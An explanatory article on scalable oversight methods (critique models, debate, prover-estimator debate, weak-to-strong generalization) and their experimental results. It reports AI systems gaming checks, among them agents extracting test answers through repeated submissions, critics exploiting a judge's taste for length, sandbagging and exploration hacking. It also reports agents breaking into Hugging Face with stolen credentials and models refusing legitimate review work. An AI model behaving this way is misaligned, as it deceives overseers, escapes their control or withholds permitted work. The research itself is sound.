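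In one of their examples, a story describes a quiet king who never gives orders and does all the work himself. Its last line thanks "king Steve. Minecraft Steve." When asked about the setting, the model described a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the answer should mention that the setting is a video game. A reviewer who skimmed the ending could easily miss this, but could confirm it in seconds after reading the critique.

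When developers use a critique model for oversight, one AI produces the work, another lists possible flaws, and a person decides which are real and grades the work. The first AI is still trained on human grades, as in ordinary human feedback training, but the grader is better informed. Saunders and colleagues found that people with this help reported about 50% more flaws.

The method relies on people being able to tell good critiques from bad ones, which is hard because the OpenAI model had to produce a critique even when the answer was perfect. It also relies on the critiques covering the flaws that matter.

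### The discriminator-critique gap

A critic might leave out a flaw because it didn't detect it or despite having detected it, and a reviewer who sees only the critique can't tell which. Saunders and colleagues proposed measuring the gap between what a model detects and what it reports by testing it in two roles. The discriminator role only requires it to judge whether the work contains a flaw, while the critic role requires it to identify the flaw. Because they had trained one model to do both, they expected that any flaw it "knows about" in one role would also be known in the other.

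The discriminator-critique gap is the difference between how often a model detects flaws and how often its critiques correctly name them. Suppose researchers give a model 100 flawed programs. As a discriminator, it flags 85 of them, and as a critic, it correctly names the flaw in 55. The gap is 30 percentage points, so the model flagged at least 30 programs without correctly naming the flaw in its critique.

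A large gap means that information about flaws isn't reaching the reviewer, so a mild critique is weak evidence that the work is sound. The model may be able to detect flaws that it can't explain, just as an experienced mechanic can hear that an engine is wrong before she can say why. But training might also have taught the model not to report some of the flaws it detects, and the gap alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

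A small gap is reassuring only about whether the model withholds information it has. A model that scores 40 in both roles has no gap but still misses 60 flaws out of 100. A model that consistently concealed flaws, in both its yes-or-no answers and its critiques, would also have a small gap. Saunders and colleagues saw no clear trend of critiques catching up with discrimination as models grew.

The measure is useful partly because it compares the model with itself, so no expert has to list everything wrong with a set of real programs. The researchers do have to know that the programs are flawed, but they can ensure this by breaking working programs. Leike recommended this approach for testing oversight methods in general. Researchers insert a known flaw, show some reviewers the original and others the sabotaged version, give some of them AI help, and count how many find the flaw.

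A member of Leike's audience objected that a model might detect that somebody had tampered with the text without knowing what the flaw was. In the example, some of the 85 flags would then reflect clumsy tampering, and the gap would look like hidden knowledge when it wasn't. Leike agreed that flaws should look natural and that this could be difficult. Researchers also need to include sound programs in the test, because a discriminator that flags everything would otherwise score 100.

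### Recursive reward modeling

A critic can only help if a person can confirm the flaws it points out. If confirming them is also too hard, developers can train another assistant to help. This is the idea behind recursive reward modeling, which Leike explained as a series of levels.

1. At level one, people judge the work alone. They might train an assistant to find bugs by checking each bug it reports.
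2. At level two, people judge harder work with the help of the level-one assistant. They can now train a model to write a whole code base, because the assistant looks for bugs in it.
3. At level three, people judge still harder work with help from level-two assistants, and so on upward.

At every level, developers train a reward model on people's assisted judgments and use it to train the next assistant. Real tasks don't divide neatly into these levels. To prove that a code base has a bug, for example, an assistant might have to write a complicated test, which could have bugs of its own and would need another assistant to check it. Leike noted that developers have to arrange the assistants so that none of them depends, through others, on its own work.

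The structure depends on people knowing when to trust an assistant. From level two upward, they rely on help with tasks they cannot evaluate directly. Leike worried that a model might understand the levels better than its trainers do. If they could check only up to level three, the model might recognize a level-four task and conclude that it can do whatever it likes. He did not know how to reliably determine a task's level.

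Mistakes can also accumulate. If each level's judgments are right 95% of the time when the level below is right, and nobody corrects the errors later, the judgments are right about 81% of the time after four levels. Leike sees something similar in companies and governments, where people constantly evaluate experts in fields they don't know. He guessed that these evaluations get worse at higher levels. He also agreed with an audience member's suggestion that level two alone would get people very far.

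### Iterated amplification

Recursive reward modeling helps a person grade answers, while iterated amplification helps her produce them. She takes a question too hard for her, divides it into smaller ones, gives each to a copy of the current model, and combines the replies. Developers then train the model to give the combined answer directly. In the next round she uses copies of this improved model, so she can take on a harder question.

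Suppose she wants to know whether a program is safe to install. She might ask which parts of it connect to the internet, what they send, and where it stores passwords. Once the model has learned to answer the whole question, she can use that question as one part of a bigger one, such as whether a company's network is secure. If she asks five smaller questions each time, then after four rounds one answer from the model stands in for answers to 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 of the original small questions.

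This method supplies an example to imitate as its signal, whereas the other methods supply a grade. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes the process as automating and amplifying a baseline human judgment. It compares this with factored cognition, in which a person breaks a difficult task into subtasks she can solve in a manageable time.

Both ideas assume that hard questions can be broken down in this way. An audit of a company's accounts probably can be, but it is less clear that someone could find a weakness in a scientific theory by combining the answers of helpers who each saw one page. The model also has to imitate the combined answer well, because any error it learns carries over into the help it gives in the next round.

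### Debate

Another member of Leike's audience said that physicists often tell him things about quantum gravity that he doesn't understand, so he has learned to get two of them to argue with each other. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) turned this approach into a training method in *AI safety via debate*.

In a debate, two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a set limit. A person decides which system said the most useful true thing, and that system wins. Developers would use the wins and losses to train the systems through self-play, the way programs have learned Go and chess. To save people's time, a second model could learn to predict their verdicts and judge most debates. After training, the system can answer questions without a debate.

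In their example, someone asks where to go on vacation. One AI debater, Alice, says Alaska. The other, Bob, says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one of them can add nothing that would change the judge's mind.

The debaters follow a single line of argument, and anyone who abandons it loses, so the judge never hears about Bali's beaches or Alaska's summers. If Alice had answered Bali by proposing Hawaii, she would have admitted that Alaska was the wrong answer. This rule keeps the debate short. The judge can rely on one line of argument because each debater had a strong incentive to choose the line that hurt its opponent most.

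Irving and colleagues compare this to Go. A novice can't tell whether a move recommended by a program that plays far better than any person is good. But she can have an equally strong program play against it to the end of the game, and then count the score.

This produces honest answers only if lying is a losing strategy. The paper's central claim is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie," but it presents whether this is true in any particular setting as an empirical question. The claim could easily be false if the judge has strong prejudices, or if a lie takes one sentence to state and much longer to correct.

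### What the complexity theorem says

*AI safety via debate* also contains a theorem about how far a debate could extend the range of questions a weak judge can answer. In it, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a computer program that can only do quick calculations.

On its own, this judge can settle only the problems in P. If one AI proposes answers for it to check, the judge can settle the problems in NP, such as sudoku. If a second AI may reply once, the judge can settle questions of the form "Is there a move that beats every reply?" Each further turn adds another layer to the question, so a third turn allows "Is there a move that leaves a winning answer to every reply?"

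According to the theorem, if both debaters play perfectly and the number of turns can grow at a reasonable rate with the size of the problem, the judge will pick the right side on every problem in a class called PSPACE. This class contains all the problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

Counting prime numbers shows how this works. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,499 primes below one million, when there are really 78,498. The judge can't count them all, so Alice has to say how many are in each half of the range. Her two numbers must add up to her total, so at least one of them is wrong, and Bob points to it. Alice then divides that half in two, and Bob again points to a wrong number. After about 20 rounds they are arguing about whether one particular number is prime, which the judge can check. About 330 rounds would be enough for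 all the numbers of up to 100 digits, although no computer could ever go through them one by one.

The paper presents the theorem as an analogy for real oversight, but the two differ in important ways. The theorem's judge is a program, so it doesn't get tired or fall for bad arguments as a human judge can. The debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computing power, so Bob always knows which half contains the lie.

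Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) addressed part of this in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. They noted that in the original version of debate, an honest debater might need to simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps, which multiplies with each small increase in the size of the problem. They designed new rules under which an honest debater needs only a manageable number of steps, even against a dishonest opponent who uses exponentially more.

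In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that this version requires the debaters to write out the whole argument in a form that people could judge. For a large program, that would mean documentation thorough enough to answer every plausible criticism in advance. The original debate was attractive because it didn't require anyone to write all this down.

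### Lies that nobody can locate

Debaters with limited computing power face the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater breaks an easy question into hard ones. The opponent knows that one of the dishonest debater's answers to them must be wrong but can't find out which.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give another example involving primes. Alice claims that a very large number is prime, when it is actually the product of two primes. A fast test can show that she is wrong, but nobody knows a fast way to find the two factors, and a widely used form of encryption depends on that difficulty. To support her claim, Alice divides the possible factors up to the number's square root into ten ranges and says that none of the ranges contains a factor.

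Nine of these statements are true and one is false. Bob has run the test, so he knows that Alice is lying, but he can only guess which range to challenge. If he guesses right, Alice divides that range into ten more. His chance of guessing right every time is one in ten after the first round and one in a million after six. As soon as he picks a wrong range, they are debating a true statement, and Alice wins. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so the lie takes her almost no effort.

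Refuting this lie is much harder than telling it, which is the reverse of what the central claim requires. The judge can't solve the problem by rejecting every long argument in which nobody has found a mistake, because she would reject honest arguments too. A dishonest argument of this kind doesn't require number theory. The problem arose spontaneously in earlier experiments by Barnes, and a business plan with 200 plausible assumptions could work the same way.

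### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues responded by having Bob, the estimator, only estimate how likely each claim is to be true, rather than find the false one. Alice, now called the prover, still breaks her claim into smaller ones. After Bob gives his estimates, she has to choose a claim where she thinks his estimate is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. The debate moves to that claim, and a person checks the final claim.

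Leaving aside a factor that changes from round to round, Alice's reward is

reward = s × (v − p)

where p is Bob's probability, v is 1 if the claim turns out true and 0 if it turns out false, and s is +1 if Alice said "too low" and −1 if she said "too high". Bob gets the opposite. In all but the last round, v comes from Bob's own estimates for the next set of smaller claims, so Alice earns a reward by exposing an inconsistency in his numbers. In the last round it comes from human judgment.

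In the factoring example, Bob can say that each range has a 90% chance of containing no factor, and that he is certain one of the ranges contains a factor. Suppose Alice picks a range and says that 90% is too low, and v is the truth. She gains 0.1 if the range is empty and loses 0.9 if it isn't. Because she can't locate the factor, she will be right nine times out of ten, and her average reward is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. Her average reward for saying "too high" is also 0. Her lie no longer wins, even though neither of them finds the factor.

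The general proof shows that Bob can always find estimates that Alice can't reliably fault, without using vastly more computing power than she does. He does this by consulting Alice's own strategy, which lets him find and correct any pattern in his errors before she can find it.

Honest provers also need protection, because a dishonest Bob could assign low probabilities to true claims. The rewards therefore grow with each round. If Bob keeps giving false estimates, they eventually contradict human judgment, and Alice then wins back more than she lost.

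### What the reply assumes

An honest prover can count on winning only if two conditions hold. Alice must be able to answer every smaller claim correctly herself, and the argument must be stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define stability with a number ρ. If the answer to each smaller claim has a chance of at most ε of being wrong, then

chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

however the errors happen to coincide. A low ρ means that small doubts about the parts cause only small doubts about the whole.

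They give the example of asking whether most studies of a drug found that it works. If 200 of 300 studies did, at least 50 of those would have to be wrong to remove the majority. Here ρ is 4, so a 1% doubt about each study creates at most a 4% doubt about the conclusion. By contrast, a chain of 100 steps that fails if any step fails has a ρ of 100, so a 1% doubt about each step could add up to 100% doubt about the conclusion. Bob can defeat such a chain by being slightly doubtful about every step, even when they are all correct.

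The protocol rejects unstable arguments because it can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones. It therefore turns down some good work, which is safer than accepting bad work. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think this is reasonable when the pieces of an argument are imprecise human judgments, and they point out that Alice needs to find only one stable way to argue her case. For code, she might supply many overlapping tests, so no single test has to be conclusive. But some correct answers may have no stable argument that an AI system can find, and nobody knows how many important questions have such answers.

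The guarantees may also be hard to use in practice. The proof's limit on Bob's effort includes the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of smaller claims at each step. This factor is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten, and arguments often become stable by relying on many separate pieces of evidence, which would make q large. The honest prover's guaranteed advantage also shrinks, to 1/4,096 with a ρ of 4 and five levels of smaller claims, although a single round can be worth as much as 1. A trained estimator might do much better than the proof requires, but training would have to pick out a very faint signal.

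An earlier preprint defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong. Three researchers found and fixed the error, and they are coauthors of the corrected version, dated July 2026.

A correct theorem about the debate game would not show that training produces debaters that play it well. In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Pfau (2025) says that before relying on debate, developers would also need evidence that training reached the honest strategy the theory predicts. A model could keep training from reaching that strategy by exploration hacking, which means never trying the behavior that training would reinforce. Its scores would level off as if training had finished.

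Pfau, who works on alignment at the UK's AI Security Institute, also described a problem that no single debate would reveal. A model might give good answers every time while steering a research project away from one direction it could have suggested. Each answer would survive any criticism because the problem is what the answers, taken together, leave out.

### Could it work on systems much smarter than people?

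Geoffrey Irving, first author of *AI safety via debate*, is now chief scientist of the organization Resolution. In August 2026 he spent 90 minutes on stage with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligent AI would probably destroy humanity. They began by surveying their disagreements (gustaf, 2026, *Transcript*). They took turns stating a belief they suspected the other would reject, and the other raised or lowered a hand to show how strongly he disagreed.

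Yudkowsky expected aligning superintelligence to be "beyond the reach of current human institutions or their close neighbors". Irving signaled strong disagreement.

This claim is about institutions as well as methods, so a better protocol would not be enough to refute it. Somebody would also have to use the protocol properly, notice if training went wrong, and be willing to stop. Irving worries about this too. When Reed asked him in an interview for 80,000 Hours how the leading companies plan to deal with misaligned superintelligence, he listed some character training (which tries to give a model good dispositions), some version of scalable oversight, and a lot of monitoring. He also said that the right time to slow down was "already". The two men can both think the situation is dangerous but differ on whether the technical problem can feasibly be solved.

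People who share Yudkowsky's pessimism have a more specific objection to debate. Training rewards a debater for winning, and the proofs cover only what it can do within the rules. A system much smarter than the judge might find other ways to win, such as manipulating her or breaking into the computer that records the verdict. The pessimists doubt that a system unable to think of such plans would be smart enough to help with the hardest problems.

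Others reply that lawyers try hard to win without trying to take over the courthouse, and that an AI system could likewise be good at finding arguments without looking for ways around the rules. The pessimists see a continuum between searching for arguments and searching for ways around the rules, and expect more capable systems to move toward the latter. OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, which is some evidence for the pessimists, but the test was of hacking, and debaters would have a different task.

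Prover-estimator debate gives a manipulative system fewer opportunities to mislead the human judge, because she checks only one small claim at the end. She still has to judge that claim correctly, since the theorem assumes that she does. If a system could reliably mislead people even about small, concrete claims, none of the methods in this family could be relied on.

Paul Christiano, who also co-wrote the debate paper, takes a position between these two. He told Patel there may be a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if companies don't slow down. That would leave people little time to work out how to control it themselves, and Patel summarizes the remaining hope as AI systems finding a solution while they rapidly improve. People would then have to judge whether an AI's plan for controlling superintelligence was sound, probably before they could safely test it.

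## How well has scalable oversight worked in tests?

To test an oversight method, researchers give a weak judge questions it can't answer reliably, add the method's help, and count how often the judge is right. The judge is sometimes a person, but more often a small AI model stands in for one because models are cheaper. Researchers then compare the result with how the judge does alone, or with consultancy, in which a single AI argues unopposed for one answer, right or wrong. So far these methods have helped in some settings and done nothing in others, and researchers are beginning to work out why.

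### Debates about a text the judge can't read

Early results for debate were discouraging. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) reported in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* that people who read short debates were not significantly more accurate than people who did not.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got much better results in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Each question was about a long story and had one right answer and one wrong one. Two copies of a strong model could read the story and argued for opposite answers, with the option of quoting passages as evidence. The judge saw the debate but not the story. Model judges were right 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate.

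A judge who hasn't read a story learns a lot from anyone who quotes it, so some of this gain may come from the quotations rather than the argument. Consistent with this, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) notes that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the text too. A person supervising an AI can often read the full text as well, such as all 40,000 lines of a program, but can't tell which line is wrong.

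*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared debate with letting the judge answer alone. Debate did better when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. Results were mixed on other tasks, including mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Debate beat consultancy on every task, but consultancy was easy to beat because the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time.

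### A critic that invents bugs

Critique models had a clearer early success with CriticGPT, which OpenAI trained to find errors in code (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). Contractors made training examples by inserting bugs into ChatGPT's code and describing each one.

The team then tested CriticGPT on code with errors that ChatGPT had made by itself. People preferred its critiques to those of paid human reviewers in 63% of cases, and it caught more bugs than the reviewers. It also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless.

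However, CriticGPT sometimes described bugs that didn't exist. A reviewer who believes such a report marks down good code that they might have graded correctly without help. When the critic was made to list more problems, it found more real bugs but also invented more. Scalable oversight relies on humans to confirm or reject a critic's objections, and contractors who worked with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone while reporting fewer false ones.

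### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues studied why debate works in some settings and not others, using 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. A strong model proposed a solution, and a second copy of that model, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. All three could see the whole problem, and neither copy had to defend a position it considered false.

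The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which averages performance on correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. They also reviewed transcripts to see how often a judge that reached the right verdict had done its own checking.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain over consultancy, in points | Judge did its own checking, without a critic | Judge did its own checking, with a critic |
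|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

In the first three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated each objection as a claim to check. If the critic said a program would fail on a certain input, the judge worked through that input. In the last two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge. These judges also checked less once they had a critic, and tended to summarize its opinion instead. Both problems appeared in the same pairs, so it is hard to say which mattered more. Five pairs is also a small sample, and the first gain fell to 7.3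 points with a simpler prompt.

Most of the benefit came from the critic's first message. When Elasky and colleagues removed the later rounds of argument from the three successful pairs, the judges gave the same verdict 94–99% of the time. For grading finished work, a single critique may therefore provide most of the benefit of a full debate and cost less to run.

The successful judges also ended up within three points of the critic's own score, so in effect they adopted its opinion. That is fine if the critic is honest, but it would be a serious problem if the critic were hiding flaws. The experiment didn't include a critic that hid flaws.

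### People and models as judges

Human judges sometimes hold false beliefs. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, including supersonic aircraft. About half of the participants started with a false belief about their topic, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Each person chose between two specific claims, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

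Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. With a single consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change small enough to be due to chance. However, the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing. Its accuracy would have moved toward 50% even if people had changed their minds at random, so the 16-point gain probably overstates how much they learned. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, produced the best result, 65.3%.

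The model judges were less consistent. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, which could be chance. The small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%, a drop that was almost certainly not chance. Several of the larger models could already answer most of the questions, so debate could not help them much. But Gemma's result shows that a weak judge can be persuaded to abandon a right answer.

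Carro and colleagues also put several model judges on a panel and let them discuss the debate. In panels made of copies of one model, judges in the minority were more likely to give up a right answer than a wrong one. The pattern reversed in panels of different models. A developer can't count on making a weak judge reliable just by running more copies of it.

Most of the evidence comes from model judges. Since people and models responded so differently, it may not reliably predict how debate would work with people.

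### Training against the judge

These experiments measured how well judges grade finished answers. A developer would also use the grades as rewards, and training would then reinforce any mistake the judge makes consistently. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether debate limits this damage. (RLAIF is human feedback training with an AI in place of the human rater.)

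In one test, researchers trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems, using the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. They used the correct answers only to measure the results. Without a critic, the model's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it was learning to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted.

In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which gained whatever reward the solver lost. The judge stayed accurate for much longer, and the solver kept its improvement. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% without a critic and 74.7% with one, while training on the correct answers reached 77.3%.

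A gain of two points is small, and Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important. Without an answer key, a developer can't see when accuracy has peaked, so she would probably keep training the first model while its rewards rose and its answers got worse.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs its critiques kept getting longer, and it soon won on almost every problem because the judge favored long arguments. The researchers fixed this by capping critiques at 50 to 150 words, depending on the experiment. They think debate training probably leads to hacking the judge by default. A word limit also prevents the critic from fully explaining some real flaws, because they take more than 150 words to explain.

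When the team weakened the judge further, the solver hacked it sooner, but letting the solver reply to the critic made up for this. So the later rounds that Elasky and colleagues found useless for grading may still help in training.

### Weak-to-strong generalization

Debate and critiques are meant to improve the judge. In weak-to-strong generalization, the supervisor stays weak, and researchers measure how far the strong model outdoes it with the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

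PGR = (result − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Here "weak" is the weak supervisor's accuracy, "ceiling" is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels, and "result" is the strong model's accuracy after training on the supervisor's labels. If these are 60%, 90% and 75%, the PGR is (75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the strong model only matched its supervisor, and 1 means it did as well as it would have with correct labels.

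The measure can make a small improvement look large. Kenton and colleagues calculated a similar figure for debate training, using the version without a critic as the baseline instead of the weak supervisor. Debate recovered 45% of the gap, but the whole gap was less than five points.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the experiment in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), training GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2. On standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap between the weaker model's performance and what GPT-4 achieves when trained on correct labels. This rose to nearly 80% when the training also encouraged GPT-4 to trust its own confident answers over the weaker model's. But ordinary training recovered only about 10% of the gap on predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the task that training from human feedback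 depends on.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this harder task to a team of AI agents. The teacher was a tiny Qwen model and the student was one eight times its size. Two of the human researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then spent five days proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing findings on a forum. They reached a PGR of 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000.

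One of their methods had a PGR of 0.78. It used the student's own preferences to estimate which of the teacher's labels were probably wrong, adjusted those labels, and trained the student on the new ones.

The methods did not always work elsewhere. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best one scored a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The second best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. Wen and colleagues also tried the label-adjusting method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production systems. It improved the score by half a point, which is within the noise. They suspect that their simple way of reading the model's preferences gave a signal too weak to correct many labels.

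The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. They could not see the test answers, but they could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Some changed a single prediction, resubmitted, and learned the right answer from whether the score rose. Others tried many random starting points and kept whichever happened to score best. On the coding task, where the student had to judge whether programs were correct, agents ran the programs instead. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries.

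### What happens as the gap widens

The overseers in these experiments were only somewhat weaker than the models they judged. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate what happens with larger gaps in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*. They modeled oversight as a game between an overseer and a stronger system that tries to get something past it, and rated both players with Elo scores, which chess players use. If O is the overseer's rating at the game and S is the stronger system's, then

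chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((S − O)/400))

Two equal players each win half the time. An overseer 400 points behind wins one game in eleven, or about 9%.

A model's skill at a particular game can differ from its general ability, so the team had models of different strengths play four games and measured how skill at each one grew with general ability. The games were debate, the party game Mafia, a war game, and one in which one model hides a backdoor in code and another looks for it. Models too weak to play a game all did equally badly, and skill leveled off among the strongest models.

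They then estimated how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points above the overseer in general ability: about 52% of the time for debate, 14% for Mafia, 10% for backdoors and 9% for the war game. All four rates fell further against stronger systems.

These estimates already allow for oversight in stages, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Suppose an overseer has a 400-point advantage over a system of equal general ability because overseeing is easier than deceiving, and that skill at the game otherwise rises point for point with general ability. If it oversees a system 400 points more capable, the advantage cancels out and it succeeds 50% of the time. Adding a model halfway between them creates two stages. Each succeeds 76% of the time, and both succeed 58% of the time. With four stages, each succeeds 85% of the time,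 but all four succeed only 52% of the time because there are more stages that can fail.

The percentages come from games between models that are now old, so they are rough guides at best. Debate was easily the most promising of the four games, but it still failed nearly half the time.

### Checking research for sabotage

Leike's plan to have AI systems do alignment research would fail if those systems sabotaged the research without anyone noticing. *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators* (Yudelson, Oza and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether debate could catch such sabotage. It used a benchmark built from nine AI safety papers, in which an auditor sees either a paper's real code or a subtly sabotaged version. People are bad at telling the two apart.

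Debate gave little or no improvement over a single model judging alone. The reason may be the one Elasky and colleagues identified, that a critic can help only if it detects problems the judge misses. Skillful sabotage may get past both.

The team had more success when it broke the task into parts. Many agents worked in parallel, each investigating one way somebody might have sabotaged the research. This raised AUROC by about 0.09. AUROC is the chance that an auditor finds a random sabotaged project more suspicious than a random honest one, so guessing scores 0.5. A gain of that size would be useful, but it was within the noise, and the work is still in progress.

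### Why an answer key may flatter a method

Researchers can score an oversight method only on tasks whose answers they know, and such tasks tend to suit these methods. A judge can quickly confirm that a program has a bug by checking one input that makes it fail, but a bad assumption in a research proposal can take longer to disprove. Elasky and colleagues chose code and puzzles because they have clear answers. They hypothesize, but have not tested, that critics would also help with less clear-cut work.

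Knowing the answers also helps researchers adjust a method until it works. They need correct labels to calculate the PGR, because the ceiling can't be calculated without them. Wen and colleagues' agents got a score after every attempt and used it to improve their methods. A person supervising a system that knows more than she does would have no such score, so she might use a method with a PGR of 0.2 and believe it was 0.97.

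The wrongdoing in these tests may also be unusually easy to find. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) had AI auditors read transcripts that people had already labeled. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do. But most of the sandbagging examples came from models that had been told to sabotage a task, and the dataset's builders had then edited those instructions out of the models' reasoning. A model that sandbagged without being told to might leave different traces, or fewer. And if a model fooled the human reviewers, they would have labeled its behavior innocent.

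Hall and Thompson concluded that AI auditors are useful for estimating how common bad behavior is, but that the models they tested aren't suitable when it is important to catch nearly every case. Two recent Claude models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to review the transcripts at all.

### Reading the Hugging Face transcripts

The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had to rely on AI oversight without known correct answers to check it against. Many of the 1,300 or so transcripts were millions of tokens long, and the three investigators also had more than 70,000 messages and files exchanged by the agents under investigation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says they gave most of the reading to other agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, many of which managed teams of further agents. This used roughly $400,000 in computing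 credits from OpenAI. The GPT-5.6 Sol agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, far more than the investigators could check closely.

The investigators did find errors. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that it had made up.

The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. During the attack, one agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, with a description that made it sound harmless. The agent that summarized this didn't make clear that the submission was malicious and deceptive. METR had a second agent review the case, and it suggested that the first summary may have been too harsh because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

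METR found no sign that its agents had lied, but wasn't confident that it would have noticed if they had. It had particular reason to worry because about 5% of the agents in the attack ran GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that was reading the evidence.

METR believes a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. But it says a similar investigation without AI would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available.

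The investigators could check their work against known answers on one small point, the timing of the agents' actions. The transcripts didn't record when each action took place, so the team reconstructed the times and checked its method against 20 exact ones that OpenAI had retrieved. It had no such records of why the agents acted as they did.

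## What can each approach catch that the other misses?

A method can catch a failure only if the failure changes something the method examines. Interpretability examines the numbers inside a network, while oversight examines the model's work, any written reasoning, and outside facts people can look up.

| Failure | What interpretability might find | Why it might find nothing | What oversight might find | Why it might find nothing |
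|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake too subtle for people | A sign that the model represents its answer as wrong | The model has no inkling of the mistake | The flaw, once a critic points to it | The critic has the same blind spot |
| Flattery | A true belief behind a false answer | Training changed the belief too | Evidence against what the user thinks | The judge thinks the same as the user |
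| Reward hacking | A signal that accompanies cheating | This kind of cheating looks different inside | The shortcut in the work | The work passes every check |
| Deception under observation | A hidden plan, or awareness of the test | No plan is active during the test | A slip or an inconsistency | The model never slips |
| Reasoning never written down | The intermediate steps | The tools can't decode them | Flaws in the finished work | The work looks fine |
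| Harm that depends on outside facts | What the model takes the facts to be | The facts aren't in the network | The facts themselves | Nobody looks, or the harm comes later |

### Mistakes, flattery and cheating

Interpretability can show what a model represents, but it doesn't provide a standard for judging the model's work. Suppose a model writes dosing software for a hospital and has learned that a kilogram is 2.02 pounds instead of about 2.20. The software overestimates every patient's weight in kilograms, so everyone gets about 9% too much of the drug. A probe for deception should not flag this, because the model isn't deceiving anyone. A researcher with perfect tools could trace the calculation and find the 2.02, but she would recognize the error only if she already knew the right figure.

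A model's activations sometimes contain a hint that its answer is wrong. When one model gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it, its strongest averaged feature was about wrong answers to number puzzles. A signal like that could show a reviewer where to look even if she didn't know the answer. It wouldn't help with the 2.02, because the model represents that as true.

Oversight is better suited to catching a wrong figure that a model has learned, since a critic with a reference book has to check only one number. But the critic needs information that the first model lacks. A second copy of the same model has probably learned the same wrong figure, in which case the discriminator-critique gap would not reveal the problem.

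Interpretability researchers can look for flattery by checking whether a model represents one answer as true while giving the one its rater wants to hear. But training could also change what the model represents as true to match the flattering answer, and then there would be no mismatch to find.

In 2023, Leike thought that interpretability had no "slam dunk" results on language models yet. As an example of what would count, he suggested examining a large reward model and discovering something about it that nobody knew. If researchers found a bad preference this way, such as one for flattery, they could prevent the behavior instead of catching it afterward.

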